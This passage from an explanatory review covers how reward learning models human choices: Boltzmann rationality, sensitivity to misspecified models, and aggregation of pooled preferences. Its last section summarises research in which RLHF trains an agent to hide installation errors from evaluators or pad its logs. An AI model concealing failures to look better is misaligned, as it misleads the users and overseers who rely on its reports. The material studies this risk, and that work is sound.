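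They attribute this to the assumption that mistakes are independent. Players repeated the same inefficient move whenever they returned to the same situation, and the model kept predicting a better one. Similarly, someone who has walked a longer route to work for four days will probably do so on the fifth, but the formula gives the same prediction on the fifth day as on the first.

Treating repeated choices as independent can also make a reward learner overconfident. Suppose β = 1 and a commuter takes the worse of two routes, with a reward lower by 1, four days in a row. If the commuter chooses independently each day, the probability of this is 0.27⁴, or 0.5 per cent, so the record looks like strong evidence that the commuter prefers that route. If the commuter picked a route once and stuck to it, the probability is 27 per cent, and the record is weak evidence.

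Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative applies the exponential to whole policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

J(π) is the policy's expected return. Observing a few moves makes the policies that would have produced them more probable. This model predicted the players nearly as well as one trained to imitate a much larger set of human games, and it adapted within a single game of less than three minutes. The drawback is the extra computation. Nobody can enumerate all policies, so the researchers trained one neural network to generate them and another to keep them varied. They did not test reward learning, but they argue that a model which cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known cannot recover the reward from behaviour. However, predicting single moves in a fast game is a demanding test, and people comparing two texts at leisure may fit the formula better.

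Choices between gambles offer a slower-paced test. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) fits a standard model of value plus random noise to each subject's choices, simulates new choices from it, and checks whether the real choices are more regular than the simulated ones. The real choices were significantly more regular for 65.3 per cent of subjects when value meant expected payoff, and for 52.9 per cent under cumulative prospect theory, which already allows for loss aversion and distorted probabilities. The extra regularity was modest, but it is evidence that much of what these models treat as noise has a pattern.

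Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, studied the kind of judgement used to train language models by asking 50 people to pick the better of two AI responses and then explain why. On four trials each, the explanation page showed the rejected response as though the participant had chosen it. Participants missed 91 per cent of these swaps, and some praised details found only in the response they had rejected. This suggests that many recorded preferences are weak. It does not show that the original choices broke the Boltzmann formula, because under the formula, people who can barely tell two responses apart would choose almost at random, and they might well miss a swap.

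*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence against random error. In two RLHF datasets, they found that annotators' inconsistencies leaned in a particular direction instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

Some departures from the formula help a robot learn. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) found in two experiments that people act differently when teaching a task than when just doing it. Standard IRL algorithms learned better from the teaching. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) points out that people also gesture to indicate their goals, and a gesture is not an attempt to earn reward. A simulated Boltzmann demonstrator neither teaches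 nor gestures, so simulations may understate what a robot can learn from a willing teacher.

### Fitting β to the person

The formula can be useful even when it is false, provided that β is fitted to data. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) asked for feedback on four known reward functions, five times each, and chose the β that best explained the answers. In simulations and in a study with real people, the fitted β led to more accurate rewards than the default of 1, even when the feedback contained systematic biases.

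They also found that overestimating β does far more harm than underestimating it. Under the formula, a mistake that lowers reward by 3 has a probability of at most exp(−3β). This bound is 5 per cent at β = 1 but about one in three million at β = 5. An observer who wrongly assumes β = 5 and sees one such mistake will all but rule out the true reward.

The stylish shoe example shows how calibration helps. If the observer already knows that the shoe is worth −2 and sees the shopper buy it 73 per cent of the time, the best-fitting non-negative β is 0. At β = 0 choices carry no information, so the observer stops learning from this shopper. That is better than wrongly concluding that blisters don't matter, but the observer also fails to learn that the immediate pleasure is worth +1.

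Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, avoid discarding everything by giving each comparison its own β. A language model estimates the probability D that a recorded preference reflects a cognitive bias, and then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

The threshold θ sets where β starts to fall, and k sets how steeply. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a comparison with D = 0.1 has a β of 0.98, while one with D = 0.9 has a β of 0.02 and hardly affects the reward model. The researchers tested this adjustment on questions designed to provoke biases, with labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. Models trained with it preferred the unbiased answer more often than models trained without it.

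However, the labels were simulated, and the method depends on a judge that can identify biased answers. For one of the two datasets, the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge's verdicts were the wrong way round, and reversed them there. In the stylish shoe example, the judge would already need information about the blisters to identify the biased answer.

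## How wrong can the inferred reward be when the model of behaviour is slightly wrong?

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of how people choose, so reward learning depends on nearly correct models producing nearly correct rewards. If they do, better psychology will steadily improve the inferred rewards, but otherwise an error too small to notice could make the inferred reward badly wrong. Two groups of researchers have studied this mathematically and reached seemingly opposite conclusions.

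### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, consider a learner that knows the form of the reward but not its weights, w. The learner fits the weights by maximum likelihood, using its model of the person. They measure the model's error by the KL divergence between the person's real policy and the modelled one, and the reward's error by the squared distance between the learned and true weights.

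Their first result covers tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any set of records, there is a possible person who differs from the model by as little as you like, but whose true weights are very far from the learned ones. Suppose an online shop lets shoppers offer any price, down to tiny fractions of a penny, and the record contains one offer, of £99.37. The learner infers that the shopper likes expensive shoes. But the shopper actually likes cheap shoes, and behaves just as the model predicts for such a person, except that they are far more likely to offer almost exactly £99.37. This quirk covers such a narrow band of prices that it adds almost nothing to the divergence between the shopper and the model, yet it accounts for the only offer in the record.

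This requires the quirk to sit exactly where the data happen to fall. A small divergence also limits how often the shopper can land in that narrow band, so the record would be very rare even for this shopper. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and think it unlikely to occur in practice.

Their second result is a guarantee. It requires strong log-concavity, which is a condition on how the probability of an action changes with the weights. If you plot the logarithm of that probability against a weight, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least some positive number c. Then

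E[‖w_learned − w_true‖²] ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(π_person, π_model)]

The average on the left is over possible sets of records, and the one on the right is over the situations the person encounters.

With plenty of data, the learned weights minimise the average of −log(probability) over the person's actions. At the true weights, this average exceeds the lowest value any model could reach by exactly the KL divergence. The learned weights do at least as well as the true ones but cannot go below that lowest value, so the two averages differ by at most the KL divergence. Strong log-concavity means that moving a distance d from the learned weights raises the average by at least (c/2)d². When d is the distance to the true weights, (c/2)d² is therefore at most the KL divergence, which gives the bound.

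The bound's usefulness depends on c. In the choice between the cushioned and the cheap shoe, the only unknown is the gap between their values. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of choosing the cushioned shoe. This is small when the choice is nearly certain, so c depends on how large a gap the modeller considers possible. The table uses an assumed divergence of 0.02 nats, which is roughly the divergence when the model predicts a 64 per cent chance of choosing the cushioned shoe and the shopper actually chooses it 73 per cent of the time.

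| Largest gap considered possible, in either direction | 2/c | Guaranteed limit on the error in the gap | Largest error possible anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.45 | 2 |
| 3 | 44 | 0.94 | 6 |
| 5 | 301 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 44,000 | 30 | 20 |

The guarantee in the last row is useless. The bound is on the squared error, so the divergence must fall by a factor of 100 to lower the error limit by a factor of 10.

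Log-concavity can fail in ordinary problems. Hong and colleagues give an example on a three-by-three grid in which moving up is the best action if the unknown weight is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. An observer who sees a person move up cannot tell which range the weight is in.

### Tests in simple games

Hong and colleagues then tested whether the effects of realistic biases are closer to the guarantee or to the adversarial example. They first used three small grid worlds, each with a goal, some lava, and a nearer waypoint worth 1. The learner had to infer the value of the goal, which was 3. Moves went astray 30 per cent of the time. Some simulated people underestimated that risk and headed for the goal too eagerly, while others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. The learner assumed they were all noisily optimal. For both biases and in all three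 worlds, small divergences were accompanied by small errors in the inferred value. The size of the divergence predicted the reward error better than the size of the bias did, because the same misjudgement of risk changed behaviour more in one world than in another.

The pattern was the same in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was. The simulated players either misjudged how strongly the engines pushed the craft or had not finished learning the game.

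For the last test, ten people played a version with simplified controls. They tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the combined recordings of their play and treated it as the true human policy. They then moved the learner's model in steps from near-optimal play towards this policy. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model improved, and a small error in the model never produced a badly wrong inferred reward.

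This is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number in each experiment, either the value of a goal or the position of a pad. A learner with so few candidate rewards has little chance to confuse very different ones.

### Comparing rewards by how they rank policies

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate allow far more candidates. In most of their results, the reward can be any function of the current state, the action and the next state. They also object to measuring error by the distance between two sets of numbers. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot but doesn't change which policy is best. Swapping rewards of 0.01 for the cushioned shoe and −0.01 for the cheap one barely changes the numbers but makes the cheap shoe the better choice.

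*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore uses a measure called STARC distance, which compares how two reward functions rank all possible policies. To calculate it, one removes from each function everything that has no effect on the ranking, scales what remains to a standard size, and takes half the distance between the results. The STARC distance is 0 if the two functions rank all policies identically, about 0.5 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they rank policies in opposite orders. The worst-case loss from optimising one reward when the other is the true one is low if and only if the STARC distance between them is small.

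With this measure, they prove that no continuous model of behaviour is robust to small changes in the observed policy. A model is continuous if slightly different rewards always lead to slightly different behaviour, as in the Boltzmann model. For example, a Boltzmann shopper with β = 1 picks the cushioned shoe 50.5 per cent of the time if it is worth 0.02 more than the cheap one, and 49.5 per cent of the time if it is worth 0.02 less. When a shopper is this close to indifferent, a one-percentage-point error in predicting behaviour is enough to reverse the inferred ranking.

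This seems harmless, because a shopper who barely cares will barely mind getting the wrong shoe. But Skalse and Abate show that the result still holds when every candidate reward function must have some standard size. This requirement doesn't exclude people who barely care, because a reward function can be large overall and still contain only a tiny part that affects behaviour. Fixing the size of that part alone would give the Boltzmann model some tolerance for error, but the modeller would then have to know in advance how strongly the person cares.

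### Harmless errors

The Boltzmann model tolerates some mistakes. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves that if the person really is Boltzmann-rational, assuming the wrong β does not change the ranking of policies. For the shopper who picks the cushioned shoe 73 per cent of the time, assuming β = 5 instead of 1 shrinks the inferred reward gap from 1 to 0.2. Every other gap shrinks by the same factor, so the trade-offs stay the same.

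This is consistent with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that overestimating β is very harmful, because the theorem assumes unlimited data and a person who differs from the model only in β. It also assumes that β is the same in every situation, so it does not cover the shopper who is more careless in the evening.

If we only need a weaker guarantee, that the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one, the Boltzmann model works for many more people. It suffices for anyone who takes every action at least sometimes and the best ones most often, even if their mistakes don't follow an exponential formula. The short-sighted shopper from the previous section fails even this weaker condition, because they usually buy the shoe that causes blisters. By contrast, a model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error.

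### How a small error in the discount factor can invent a reward

Skalse and Abate prove in a few lines that any error in the discount factor γ, however small, removes the guarantee.

Let Φ be a function that gives each state a number, called its potential. Change the reward for every move from a state s to a state s′ by adding

γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is called potential shaping. For someone who discounts at γ₁, the additions along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on come to

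[γ₁Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ₁[γ₁Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ₁²[γ₁Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next, and in the long run only −Φ(s₀) is left. The total reward of every path from the same starting point changes by that amount, so the person behaves exactly as before and the shaping can't be detected from their behaviour.

Now suppose someone evaluates the same reward function with a different discount factor, γ₂. The addition can be rewritten as

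γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets cancels along the path as before, but the last term remains as a real reward for entering s′. If γ₁ = 0.99, γ₂ = 0.98 and Φ(s′) = 1,000, that reward is 10 units each time the agent enters s′.

For example, suppose a shopper can either go straight to the till, which earns 5, or walk past the insoles first, which earns nothing. If the insoles have a potential of 1,000 and everything else has a potential of 0, the walk to the insoles earns an extra 990, and the step from there to the till loses 1,000. At γ = 0.99, the detour is still worth 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0, so the shopper goes straight to the till. At γ = 0.98, the detour is worth 990 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 10, which is 5 more than the direct route.

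Two shoppers who both discount at 0.99, one with the original reward and one with the shaped reward, behave identically. A learner that wrongly assumes 0.98 must therefore infer the same reward for both. Their true rewards disagree about the detour at 0.98, so the learner must be wrong about at least one of them. If both rewards are instead shaped with a large enough potential, positive for one shopper and negative for the other, the invented reward outweighs everything else, and the two true rewards become almost exact opposites. Whatever the learner infers will then be at a STARC distance of about 0.5 or more from at least one of them, which is no better than an unrelated reward.

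Judging the result by the shoppers' own discount factor of 0.99 does not help. Their true rewards are then equivalent, but the learner's candidate rewards, which fit equally well at 0.98, disagree with one another at 0.99. Estimating γ more accurately does not help either, because a potential of 100,000 produces the same 10 units when the two values are 0.99 and 0.9899. Skalse and Abate presumed in their 2023 paper that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to nearly correct policies, but their later theorem shows that this is not guaranteed.

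Errors about the dynamics (how likely each action is to lead to each outcome) have a similar effect. Suppose we assume that an online order arrives in the right size half the time. A reward of 500 for the right size and −500 for the wrong one then averages zero, and so does the reverse, so we cannot tell from the shopper's decision to order which reward is right. If the true chance is 51 per cent, ordering is worth 10 under the first reward and −10 under the second.

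These two results are about behaviour that unfolds over several steps. When a labeller compares two finished responses, the Bradley–Terry formula has no discount factor or dynamics to get wrong.

### Why the two analyses disagree

Hong and colleagues' guarantee and Skalse and Abate's theorems are compatible. Strong log-concavity requires the probability of the person's behaviour to change whenever the weights change. If shaping is possible, the reward can change a great deal while the behaviour stays the same. The curvature in that direction is then zero, so no positive c exists and the guarantee does not apply. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single reward fits the data best. They acknowledge that this assumption is strong, and make it to study misspecification separately from ambiguity. Skalse and Abate reply that the assumption is false in most real cases, and that log-concavity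 is an opaque condition that nobody has shown to be typical.

The effect of a small error also depends on how the similarity between two models is measured. Hong and colleagues mention a similar split in Bayesian statistics. Houman Owhadi and colleagues showed in 2015 that two similar models can lead to opposite conclusions, while Björn Sprungk showed in 2020 that inference is stable under a different measure of similarity.

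The remaining difference is that Hong and colleagues limit the error averaged over possible records, whereas Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that holds for every possible reward function, so one strange example is enough to break it. Few people have preferences like a reward of 990 for approaching the insoles and −1,000 for leaving them, and a learner that favours simple rewards would be unlikely to infer them. Skalse and Abate accept that their framework can exclude such unlikely rewards. If the true reward very probably belongs to some restricted set, and the learner only considers rewards in that set, then a guarantee for the set holds with the same high probability.

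The important issue is therefore how much the modeller already knows about the form of the reward. A reward built from a few weighted features usually can't express large shaping terms, and Hong and colleagues' bound may apply. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, which had only 64 candidate rewards, rough knowledge of a person's bias was often enough. Such restrictions help only if they allow the true reward. A neural network that can represent almost any reward function is closer to the situation that Skalse and Abate describe.

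Even where Hong and colleagues' results apply, the numbers can be unhelpful. They prove that if the person discounts at γ and the model at γ′, the divergence between their policies is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

With two actions and rewards of at most 1, discount factors of 0.5 and 0.4 give a limit of 1.3 nats. Factors of 0.99 and 0.98 give 200 nats, which rules out almost nothing. The limit is loose, and the actual effect in the grid worlds was small. But even in the optimistic analysis, theory gives little reassurance about people who plan far ahead.

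In a longer treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate recommend using IRL cautiously, checking the learned rewards carefully, and combining demonstrations with other sources of data. This advice seems right for anyone who wants to know what a person values. It matters less if the aim is only to imitate the person, because a wrong reward that reproduces the right behaviour is good enough for that.

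### Can the learner work out how people choose as well?

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) prove, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that without further assumptions the model of behaviour cannot be learned from the same data as the reward. Learning the model from that data is therefore not enough to avoid the danger of a wrong one.

They split behaviour into a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions. An observer sees only the actions. The shopper from the earlier example, who picks the cushioned shoe 73 per cent of the time, may prefer it and usually manage to choose what they prefer. They may prefer the cheap shoe and usually choose wrongly. Or they may have no preference, only a habit of picking the two shoes in those proportions. All three accounts fit the observed choices perfectly. More data will not help, because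 a planner that reliably gets everything backwards, paired with the opposite reward, produces the same behaviour in every environment.

Mindermann and Armstrong show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not resolve this ambiguity either. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. We can turn a program for the true planner and reward into the reversed explanation by adding two short instructions, one that flips the sign of the reward and one that flips it back inside the planner. We can also run the program to find out what the person does, then write a planner that does exactly that and ignores rewards. Each of these false explanations is at most slightly more complex than the true one, and the second could well be simpler.

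The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two physical theories always make the same predictions, we can use either one. But two accounts of the shopper can make identical predictions and still imply different answers about which shoe a helpful assistant should recommend.

Inferring the reward also requires what Mindermann and Armstrong call a normative assumption, a claim about what counts as a mistake, which nobody can derive from behaviour alone. The proof does not show that this assumption has to be elaborate. Requiring β to be positive in the Boltzmann formula is already one, since it excludes people who systematically choose what they like least. We often make similar assumptions about each other, such as when we take someone's regret as a sign that they made a mistake. The result is therefore more a reason to state which assumptions the inference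 depends on than to give up on learning people's biases.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner in practice. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people with various biases planned in grid worlds, then used it to infer those people's rewards. One version first learned the planner from tasks with known rewards, while another started from a near-optimal planner. In both versions, the researchers supplied the kind of assumption that the impossibility proof shows is needed.

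Learning the planner could lead to better inferences than assuming the wrong bias, but using a neural network in place of an exact planner lost more accuracy than this gained. The researchers concluded that a middle way was needed between learning everything from data and relying on what psychologists know about biases. Neural networks have improved greatly since 2019, so the approximation may be much less of an obstacle today, but a normative assumption is still needed.

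### Keeping every reward that fits

Another approach is to accept that the data leave several rewards possible. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the set of all rewards consistent with the feedback the feasible set. Most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of this set and treat it as the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the answer with the smallest worst-case error across the set.

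They illustrate this with a simulated person, Alice, who drives along a three-lane road and values the objects in her path. A ball is worth 0.7 to her, a square 0.1 and a triangle 0.2. The learner doesn't know these values and has to estimate, from six pieces of feedback, how much better Alice would like always steering right than always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. Across the feasible set, the answer ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which cannot be wrong by more than 0.82. A learner that picked an arbitrary reward from the set could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

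The range may be more useful than the estimate. It includes both positive and negative numbers, so six pieces of feedback are not enough to establish which policy Alice prefers. A method that returned a single reward would have hidden this.

The guarantee depends on the true reward being in the feasible set, so a wrong model of behaviour can still invalidate it. But the model can be much less specific than the Boltzmann formula. For one kind of feedback, Lazzati and Metelli assume only that the person's behaviour falls short of the best possible by at most some amount t.

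The shopper with the blisters buys the stylish shoe 73 per cent of the time, although its total value is −2, so they lose 1.46 per visit on average compared with never buying it. If the modeller sets t = 1.5, the feasible set runs from −2.05 to 5.56 and includes the true value. Its midpoint, 1.75, still has the wrong sign, but the width of the set shows that this estimate could be off by 3.8. If the modeller sets t = 1, the set runs from −1.37 to 3.70. It excludes the true value, though its narrower range looks more informative, and the modeller could not detect the error from the record of purchases.

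## What is lost when human comparisons are read as one score?

Developers fit the Bradley–Terry model to people's comparisons of language-model responses. This model is Boltzmann rationality for two options, and its derivation from random errors describes one person, whose underlying preferences Zeng and colleagues assume are complete and consistent. But a preference dataset pools the answers of many people, and the reward model receives the prompt and the response without any record of who judged them.

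A 60 per cent win rate for A over B can mean that everyone finds the choice difficult and leans slightly towards A, or that 60 per cent of people firmly prefer A and 40 per cent firmly prefer B. The fitted gap in scores is the same in both cases.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose response A is worth 1 unit of utility more than response B to 60 per cent of users, and B is worth 10 units more than A to the other 40 per cent. If everyone reports their preference without error, A wins 60 per cent of comparisons, and the fitted score favours A by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. But average utility favours B by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4. The fitted score would still favour A by 0.41 if B were worth 1,000 units more to the minority.

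Mistakes can improve the result. If everyone is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the majority picks A only 73 per cent of the time, and the minority almost never does. A then wins 44 per cent of comparisons, and the score favours B by 0.25. How often the majority picks B gives some information about how little they care. Once β exceeds ln 5, or about 1.61, the majority picks B too rarely and the score favours A again.

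Statistics alone can't settle whether B should win. The figure of 3.4 is meaningful only if one person's 10 is comparable with another person's 1, and a developer might reasonably prefer majority rule to a rule that favours whoever feels most strongly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) warns that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. But fitting a Bradley–Terry model is not the same as majority rule either.

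They use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a labeller's income. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of these customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but it leaves poorer students without information they need to work out how to pay for college.

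Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when hidden context is present, the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda count, which is the share of comparisons a response wins, averaged over all its opponents. Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three responses A, B, C, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time. B beats A only 40 per cent of the time but always beats C, so it averages 70 per cent and gets the highest score, although most people like A best. B's fitted score is about 0.3 higher than A's, which implies that A beats B 42 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 60 per cent.

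Nobody prefers C to B, yet the result depends on C. If C made up less than a fifth of the responses that the developers sampled for comparison, A would get the highest score. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) prove more generally, in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, that whenever no set of scores fits the preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on how often each response appears in the data. Labellers can also exploit the Borda count. If the people who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40 per cent and A would win.

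Hidden context can come from the developers' own instructions. In a public dataset from Anthropic, labellers chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Training data and type of score | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with people about helpfulness |
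|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, one score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, one score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, a distribution of scores, judged by its low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The reward model in the last row gives each response a distribution of possible scores. A response that is helpful but harmful tends to get a wide distribution, because its labels conflict. The researchers judged each response by a score near the bottom of its distribution, which penalises such conflict. The improvement came from this cautious choice of score, because the same model judged by its average score rated the harmful answer higher 32.1 per cent of the time, which is worse than the single score.

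### What pooled comparisons cannot reveal

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. The example with a mild majority shows why. If the majority instead preferred A by 10 and the minority preferred the other option by 1, errorless labellers would produce exactly the same data, but A would have the higher average utility.

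Pooled comparisons also hide what kinds of people are in the population. Suppose half of the labellers rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, or if everyone tosses a coin. B is everyone's second choice in the first population and A is in the second, so a developer looking for a compromise would want to tell them apart. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that comparisons of two responses cannot identify such types of labeller, and that rankings of three or more are necessary. In this example, asking each person to rank all three responses would reveal the compromise.

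How much average utility can this missing information cost? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study people who are each Boltzmann-rational with the same β but have different utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. If each person gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

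(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

when there are many possible responses. Without a KL penalty, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of this number.

| β | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Proven upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The proof constructs a population that splits 50–50 on every pair of responses. With β = 5, about 2.5 per cent of people give response A a utility of 1 and every other response 0, while the rest give A a utility of 0 and every other response 0.01. When A is compared with another response, the minority almost always picks A, and the majority picks the other response slightly more often than not. The two effects cancel, so no method can identify A from the comparisons, even though its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other response.

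The distortion grows with β because people who choose more reliably reveal less about how strongly they prefer a response. These are worst cases, and an ordinary population may lose much less. With a limit on KL divergence, RLHF's worst case can grow exponentially with β. The limit can rule out the response that people compared most often, leaving a choice between two responses whose relative scores are badly wrong.

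The same bounds apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' choices between two anonymous answers. For large β, another model on the list could in principle be nearly β times as useful to the average user as the top-ranked one.

### Consistent people, cyclic majorities

Suppose three labellers compare a short, a detailed and a cautious answer to a medical question.

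| Labeller | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Short | Detailed | Cautious |
| Ben | Detailed | Cautious | Short |
| Chloe | Cautious | Short | Detailed |

Each labeller is consistent, but two of the three prefer the short answer to the detailed one, two prefer the detailed answer to the cautious one, and two prefer the cautious answer to the short one. These majorities form a cycle, so no set of scores can match all three. The Bradley–Terry fit gives the three answers the same score and so predicts a 50 per cent chance of either answer being preferred in each pair, although the labellers split two to one.

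Munos and colleagues give a numerical version of this example and propose a method called Nash learning from human feedback. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. Training then looks for the policy π that does best against its strongest opponent:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π's response beats π′'s response)

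The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching. If a policy always gives the short answer here, an opponent that always gives the cautious one beats it two times out of three. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins half of its comparisons against any opponent. Because the game is symmetric, some policy can guarantee winning at least half of its comparisons, whatever the preferences are.

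Nash learning also guarantees the lowest distortion of any method, as Gölz and colleagues prove, and it keeps this guarantee under any limit on KL divergence. It is also more stable. When a population is nearly balanced between such cyclic preferences, a small change in its make-up can change which response has the highest Bradley–Terry score, but it changes the Nash policy only a little.

However, an even chance of winning is a modest guarantee. In the population with the mild majority and errorless answers, Nash learning always outputs A, because A beats B 60 per cent of the time. The minority loses as much as under RLHF. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) shows that this also limits the benefit of letting users choose among several responses. If the policy almost always gives the majority's favourite answer, ten responses will be roughly ten copies of it. The paper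 proves that in some cases, no number of samples from a Nash policy can guarantee a win rate more than slightly above a half.

Their alternative preserves variety by training the policy in a game with more players. If users can pick the best of k responses, this method guarantees a win rate of k/(k + 1) against any policy that gives one response. That is two-thirds for two responses and 90 per cent for nine, and no method can guarantee more in general.

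There is less evidence about how much Nash learning helps in practice. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text and used a larger language model as the judge. Their best Nash-trained model won about 60 per cent of comparisons with an RLHF baseline, but they say the experiment was not meant to show that either method is better. The two methods used different learned preference models, and a difference in the quality of those models could account for the gap.

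In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) criticise Nash learning as more pessimistic than RLHF because it prepares for the worst possible opponent. They also find that if the log-odds of every preference are a difference of two scores, Nash learning on those log-odds has the same solution as RLHF. If this is nearly true, the solutions are close.

Developers can check for cycles by adding up log-odds around a triangle of responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that A beats B, that B beats C and that C beats A must add up to zero. For Ana, Ben and Chloe they add up to 3 × ln 2, or 2.08. Even if the total is zero, the scores may not reflect average utility. With only two responses, for example, there is no triangle to check, and the majority with a mild preference still outvotes the minority with a strong one.

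### Evaluators who see only part of the work

Even a single evaluator with stable preferences can mislead a reward model, because people can only judge what they see. An AI agent may run dozens of commands and visit many web pages before writing the short report that the evaluator reads.

Suppose an agent tries to install a program and succeeds half the time. A success is worth 4 to the user, and a failure with a visible error message is worth −1. If the agent hides the message, a failure is worth −5, because the user discovers it later. The evaluator sees only a log. When the log shows neither a success nor an error, the evaluator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90 per cent chance that it never tried, which would be worth 0. The evaluator therefore values a hidden failure at −0.5 and prefers it to a visible one at −1.

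| The agent's policy | True average return | Average return as it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Try, and show errors | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Try, and hide errors | −0.5 | 1.75 |
| Do not try | 0 | −0.5 |

RLHF would train the agent to hide errors, although doing nothing would be better for the user. If the evaluator thought a silent log was more than 20 per cent likely to conceal a failure, showing errors would look best.

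This is a simplified version of an example in Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that evaluators are Boltzmann-rational about the return they expect given what they have seen. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF then learns how good each course of events looks, and training maximises that. Two kinds of failure can follow:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that, compared with the truly best policy, the learned policy looks better to evaluators and makes them overestimate its return by more on average.
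- *Overjustification* means that the learned policy makes evaluators underestimate it less, but its true return is lower.

Overjustification can occur when an installer prints nothing on success. A sceptical evaluator who sees no output assumes the agent skipped the job, so the agent learns to print long logs that nobody wants to read.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur under two conditions. What the evaluator sees must follow from what happened without any randomness, and the policy that looks best must differ from the one that is best. The argument is short. For any policy,

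apparent return = true return + average overestimate − average underestimate

The learned policy has a higher apparent return than the best policy but a lower true return. Its overestimate must therefore be larger, its underestimate smaller, or both. This argument does not assume that the agent intends to deceive anyone.

Developers who know exactly what evaluators believe when they see each log can include those beliefs in the model of human choice. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, and found the best policy in three. In the fourth, the feedback was ambiguous because a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages. Comparisons therefore revealed only the average value of the two kinds of success. A reward function could fit the feedback perfectly while giving an enormous bonus for success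 with messages suppressed and an offsetting penalty for success without suppression.

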